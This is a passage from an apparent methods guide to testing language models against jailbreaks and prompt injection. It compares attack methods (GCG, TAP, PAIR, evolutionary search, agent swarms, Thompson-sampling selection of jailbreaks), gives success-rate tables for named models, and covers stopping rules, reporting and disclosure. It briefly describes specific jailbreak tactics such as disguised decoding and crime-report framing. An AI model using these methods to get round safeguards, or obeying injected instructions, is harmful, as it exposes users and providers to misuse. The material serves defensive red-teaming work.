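Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. Few real attackers fit that description. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should limit the attacker's computation, because an attack on a language model took 100,000 to a million times as much as one on an image classifier. On this view, a defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs is useful even if it can eventually be broken. They also note that outsiders rarely have access to a company's filter, and that successful commercial systems such as Apple's Face ID get much of their security from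 keeping their parameters secret.

Nasr and colleagues reply that their aim was to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with modern encryption. But they don't think a defence counts as secure in this sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it within a day.

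The results weaken the objection further. The evolutionary search was limited to 800 queries, and successful attacks typically took between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. PIGuard raised the typical number on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13 to 46, which is not a serious obstacle. Keeping the defence secret also gave little protection, since MELON failed 76% of the time against a search that used no information about it.

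A limit on the attacker's budget is therefore a reasonable part of a test, but it doesn't justify using an attack that ignores the defence. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, found that the attacker's capability also matters. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 agents worked in pairs, shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. They tried to make the target model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's task. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt.

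| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared fully robust against the weaker attacker, but the stronger attacker, with about twice as many queries, succeeded in a third of the scenarios. Memory between scenarios also helped attackers. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of strategies, the target resisted in 34% of scenarios. When the attackers started with an empty list and added each strategy that worked, the target resisted in only 5%.

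Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences around the models and chose harmless goals so that the models could not resist just by recognising harm. These numbers therefore don't measure how often a deployed Gemini assistant would do something dangerous. The study is better evidence of how tests can mislead. Attacks collected from a public human competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models, but those are old attacks replayed on new models.

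### Defences that have held up better

Some newer systems resist adaptive attacks better than the twelve defences from 2025. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG and TAP to AgentDojo. On a small Qwen model, TAP succeeded 45% of the time and GCG 24%. On GPT-5, TAP succeeded less than 10% of the time, although it broke 30% of the cases at least once in four attempts. Attacks found on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, so an outsider would have to attack it directly.

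The most promising form of training includes an adaptive attacker, an approach that had worked for images. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 this way, using GPT-Red as the attacker. It calls GPT-5.6 its most robust model against prompt injection so far, but also says that robustness is "far from solved". *WARD* (2026) presents a detector for web-browsing assistants, trained in repeated cycles against an attacker that adapts to it. The detector caught nearly all injections, including those aimed at the detector itself. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports stable results for a jailbreak detector against a random search and three attacks that used the detector's feedback, including TAP. All these developers tested their own systems, as did the developers of the twelve broken defences, so the results need confirmation from someone who is trying to break the systems.

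*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that spent hundreds of rounds trying to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that didn't fail was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each reply before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits passwords and keys, which a program can recognise exactly, but it would be much harder to write one for dangerous advice, which can take many forms.

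Another option is to have the assistant plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that an injected instruction can't add a step. CaMeL works this way. It was not among the twelve defences because the attack could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. But Nasr and colleagues point out that such designs suit only some tasks. An assistant that has to read an email to find out what to do next cannot plan everything in advance.

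Some developers now state more carefully what they have tested. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that rewrites prompts, used only fixed attacks and claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the defence's rules. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, did try an adaptive attack. In most of its tests, the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper leaves these runs out of its results rather than reporting a success rate of zero, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

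## Choosing a set of techniques and reporting the result

Before an authorised test, the tester and the system's owner agree in writing on which model version and accounts it covers, how much it may cost, what counts as a success, and who may see any adversarial prompts that work. They also decide whether the provider's monitoring stays on. If it does, account suspensions will cut some searches short. This is realistic when testing the whole service, but it can hide weaknesses in the model and its filters.

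### Matching the search to access and defence

The table gives a starting point. The third column suits a budget of up to about 100 target calls per request, and the fourth suits thousands of calls or hours of GPU time.

| Access | Main defence | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Refusal training | TAP or PAIR | GCG from several starting suffixes, random search |
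| Weights of the model and the filter | Safety filter | Attacker model that rewrites whole prompts | GCG with a loss that covers both |
| Output scores | Refusal training | Handwritten templates, TAP or PAIR | Random search from a handwritten prompt |
| Text only | Refusal training | Handwritten templates, ReNeLLM, TAP | Best-of-N with varied wording as well as character noise |
| Text only | Safety filter | Rewording by an attacker model, re-encoding | Evolutionary search adapted to the filter |
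| Only a web page or email that an assistant reads | Any | Static templates, then TAP | Evolutionary search or a trained attacker |

More access to a model lets a tester use more methods and rules none out. A tester who has the weights should still run attacks that need only text, because a model can resist GCG completely but be vulnerable to TAP, as R2D2 was. A tester who knows how the defence works should adapt at least one attack to it.

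### Covering different kinds of failure

The methods in a set should differ in the feedback they use and in the part of the prompt they change, as GCG and PAIR do.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran four methods on three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five judge models classified it as one. The table shows success rates in percent.

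| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encodings and templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |
| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| PAIR (about half of the requests) | 7.66 | 4.70 | not run |
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

A tester using only the fixed templates would have found almost nothing in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. A tester using only TAP would have rated Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 about equal and missed that persuasion works much better on the newer model. Part of that difference may be due to Franco's use of a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1.

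The best kind of feedback also depends on the target. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks on ten models. On GPT-4, attacks that used the target's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, while attacks that tried several candidates without learning from them averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the second group did better, averaging 50.9% against 26.8%.

Every set should include the plain requests as a baseline. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open models and found that the models answered an average of 44% of the harmful requests with no jailbreak. The strongest jailbreak on average, libertas, raised this to 73%, a gain of 29 percentage points. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tried each request ten times for its own baseline and counted the model as compliant if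 any reply passed its evaluators.

How much human testers add to automated methods depends on what they are free to do. FAR.AI's expert chose combinations from a fixed list of techniques and found far more universal jailbreaks than random choice did. But the expert's success rates across models and domains closely tracked those of the random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert had mostly improved attacks on weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. People probably need to write their own prompts to find new kinds of failure, as competitors did in the study by Nasr and colleagues, where together they broke all 29 scenarios.

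### Screening, then confirming on fresh requests

Running every technique on every request wastes most of the budget on techniques that don't work. FAR.AI had 1,500 combinations of techniques and 360 requests, which would have meant 540,000 attempts per model. It used three rounds instead:

1. Each combination ran on 8 requests in each of five domains, for a total of 60,000 attempts per model. It advanced in a domain if it worked on at least 4 of the 8.
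2. The survivors ran on 24 new requests from that domain and again had to work on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations ran on all 72 of the domain's requests. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal.

The first round is crude but discards few good combinations. A combination with a true success rate of 75% has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests, while one with a true rate of 10% has a 0.5% chance. Among 1,500 combinations that weak, seven or eight would still pass by luck, with first-round success rates of at least 50%. Testing on the 24 new requests would eliminate practically all of them.

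The same effect inflates any result that a tester reports from the screening data. Suppose 50 techniques each work on 20% of requests, and the tester tries each on ten. There is an 81% chance that at least one will succeed on five or more, giving it an apparent success rate of at least 50%. The tester should therefore estimate the final rate only on requests that were not used to select the techniques. FAR.AI's third round mixes 40 new requests with the 32 from earlier rounds, so its final rates may be slightly too high.

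A screen can also be too long. FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, taking the median over the five domains. The estimate was $925 without a screen, $122 with a screen of three requests, $164 with eight and $323 with thirty.

### Steering trials with a bandit algorithm

A bandit algorithm shifts trials towards successful techniques while the test is still running. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to spend coins to learn which machine pays best.

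Thompson sampling, a common version, keeps a record of each technique's successes and failures. Before each trial, it draws a random success rate for each technique from the range its record makes plausible. It then uses the technique with the highest draw and records the result. It will usually choose a technique with six successes in ten trials over one with a single success in ten, but it will still give more trials to a technique that failed its only trial, because one result is little evidence.

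Shukla and colleagues had 9,036 requests for this learning phase. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on each would have taken about 633,000 target calls per model, while the bandit used one call per request. They then applied what it had learned to 1,239 new requests. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of them, compared with 6% for libertas, the jailbreak with the best average across models. A tester who used only libertas would have thought the model nearly immune. With five different jailbreaks per request, the best algorithm averaged a 97% success rate across the 15 models.

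Shukla and colleagues also warn against screening jailbreaks on only the first few requests. They searched for a misleading order of requests and found one in which testing on the first 129 favoured a jailbreak that succeeded on only 5.1% of the new requests to one Llama model. Thompson sampling reached 67.2% with the same order. But a success rate measured on 129 random requests has a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points, so a tester who shuffles the requests first can easily tell 5% from 67%.

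The greater danger for a safety test is that a bandit algorithm maximizes the average success rate. Suppose technique A works on 60% of requests and technique B works on a different 5%. In 1,000 trials, Thompson sampling would use B only about ten times. There is a 60% chance that all ten would fail, in which case the tester would never learn that B exposes a separate weakness.

To prevent this, the tester can reserve a minimum number of trials for each technique. With 59 trials on random requests, B would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The tester can also give recent results more weight and remove each request from the pool once a technique has broken it. A's success rate then falls as the requests it can break run out, and the algorithm starts choosing B more often. If some domains matter more than others, each should have its own bandit so that easy requests in one don't affect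 the choice of techniques in the others.

Requiring new attacks to reach a minimum success rate has a similar drawback. In Zhou and colleagues' AutoRedTeamer system, an agent revises any new attack that succeeds on less than 30% of a validation set. This is a sensible way to catch faulty code, but none of the eight methods they compared reached 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tester who discarded every attack below such a threshold could end up with none to use on a resistant model.

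### When to stop

More methods are worth running as long as they keep raising the union success rate. A workable rule, set before the test, is to stop after three methods in a row have each raised it by less than one percentage point. The three should come from different families, and each should first have succeeded on a model known to be weak. Otherwise, the tester may stop too early because the methods were nearly identical or their code was broken.

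This rule can still end a test too early. On gpt-oss-120b, half of the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues ran never succeeded, and the average success rate was 9%. But Mousetrap, which has the model decode a disguised request step by step, succeeded on 82% of requests, and RTS-Attack, which hides the request in a crime report, succeeded on 51%. A tester who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would have had a 69% chance of picking neither.

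Briefly screening every attack protects against this better than a longer run of the first few. Trying all 30 attacks on ten random requests each takes only 300 runs, and the chance that RTS-Attack never succeeds would be less than one in a thousand. The tester can then apply the stopping rule to the full runs that follow.

### What no successes can prove

Suppose an attack succeeds on none of 200 requests, sampled independently from the kind of request that matters. If the attack's true success rate on such requests is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

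p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 1.5%

If none of n requests succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n for larger samples. A rate above the upper limit would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time.

| Requests, no successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The sample size is the number of independent requests, not the number of prompts. If the 200 prompts were 20 requests, each paraphrased ten times, the bound could be as high as 13.9%. If the judge misses about a quarter of real successes, the bound for 200 independent requests rises from 1.5% to about 2%.

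The bound applies only to the attack that the tester ran, with the same budget and on the same kind of request. It does not cover a longer run, a different attack, or requests in another language or domain. If five attacks all fail on the same 200 requests, the 1.5% bound applies to the share of requests on which at least one of the five would succeed, but it still does not cover any other attack.

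### Tools and published attacks

HarmBench has fixed requests and standard attacks, so it is useful for comparisons with published results. Nvidia's garak is a scanner suited to a quick first pass. It sends a large library of ready-made probes and checks the replies with automatic detectors. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for building tests, with components that re-encode prompts, hold conversations with the target and score the replies.

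Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues built, turns research papers into working attacks. One AI agent writes a plan from the paper, a second writes the code, and a third checks the code against the plan. This takes an average of 28 minutes per attack. When the researchers reran 30 attacks under conditions close to the originals, the success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published rates.

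Individual results differed from the published rates by more than that average suggests. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above. The procedure favoured high results, because an extra round of repairs ran only when an attack fell more than 10 points short. The repairs reduced the average shortfall on the six attacks that received them from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the overall average would have been about 1.5 points below the published rates.

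Giving the agents the original code as well as the paper raised the average success rate of five selected attacks from 66.5% to 86.3%. The success rate of one complex attack, GTA, rose by 48.6 percentage points. Papers often omit details such as retry rules and default settings, and an attack built without them can be much weaker than the one its creators tested. A tester should count an attack's failure as evidence of robustness only if the attack comes close to its published success rate on a model from the original paper.

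Fang and colleagues point out that papers and code repositories may contain prompt injections aimed at the agents that read them. Testers should run downloaded attack code in an isolated environment, without access to passwords or to attack strings that worked in other tests.

### What developers report

Anthropic's published results show why the number of attempts matters. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports prompt-injection success rates by setting and number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

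Later models did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that users face, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5.

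Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's summary of the Claude Fable 5 card, lists a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. A rate like this is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If at least one attempt succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios, the model is very robust. If 0.41% of all attempts succeeded, and the successes were spread evenly across scenarios, about 56% of scenarios would have had at least one successful attack.

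Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports prompt-injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5. It also states that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". The weight of this finding depends on which attacks the testers ran and for how long.

OpenAI's earlier system cards gave less information about repeated attempts. In a comparison of older models, VentureBeat describes the testing of o1, o3 and o4-mini as single-attempt, while Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with a reinforcement-learning attacker that made 200 attempts. OpenAI's newer attacker, GPT-Red, can revise its attacks after testing them, and Google DeepMind's agent swarms could make up to 320 queries per scenario. Readers can't use these figures to rank the three companies' models, because the attackers, scenarios and budgets differ.

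### What the test report should contain

Another tester should be able to repeat the test from the report, apart from any details withheld for safety. The report should state:

- the exact model version, test dates, system prompt, reasoning level, output limit and active filters
- the tester's access and knowledge of the defence
- the source of the requests, how the tester sampled them, and which ones served for screening or tuning
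- the version and settings of each attack, the attacker model, and how much tuning each attack received
- the success rate at several budgets, with attacker calls and computation listed separately
- the judge's instructions and threshold, and its error rate on replies from this test that people have checked
- the results for each method, for the plain requests and for the union
- every search that failed, ended early or never ran, with the reason

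Small differences in set-up can affect the results. FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning level but ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have put Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage, yet they were the two models that remained unbroken. Readers can see this only because FAR.AI published the settings.

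A pooled success rate is a poor substitute for the union, which is the share of requests broken by at least one attack. Franco combines TAP and the persuasive rewrite by dividing all successes by all attempts, which gives 8.19% for Fable 5.1. That is lower than TAP's rate alone (8.75%), even though adding a second attack cannot reduce the number of broken requests. Together, the two attacks broke between 8.75% and 16.4% of the requests, depending on how much their successes overlap.

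Keeping each judge's verdict also helps. When Franco's five judges reviewed the same 6,840 replies, four each rated between 58% and 67% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% harmful. With the separate verdicts, a reader who prefers a different rule, such as three votes out of five, can recalculate the results without repeating the test.

Franco also marks the attacks not tried on Fable 5.1 as "not run" and explains that the PAIR campaign ended because of its cost. Readers could have taken an empty cell or a zero to mean that the model had resisted those attacks.

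### Handling and disclosing working strings

Testers should encrypt working strings, limit access to the people who need them, and refer to them by number in the report. They should protect the model's replies at least as carefully, because a correct answer to a dangerous request may do harm long after the developer has fixed the weakness. For prompt injection, testers can avoid much of this risk by choosing a harmless goal, such as the limerick about cheese.

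The developer should receive the full details first, including the prompt, settings, reply and date, so that its staff can reproduce the failure. If the prompt also works on other companies' models, those companies need the same warning. The tester and the developers can then agree on a publication date that leaves time for a fix.

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of its results before publication and removed operational details from the public version. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version if they state who they are and how they will use it. The public version includes the success counts, costs and testing procedure, so readers can judge the results without seeing a working attack.

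After a fix, the tester should repeat the original attack and also try new variants of it. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, providers often block the exact wording of well-known prompts, but the technique still works in a new form. A system could therefore pass a retest that uses only the original prompt and still be vulnerable.
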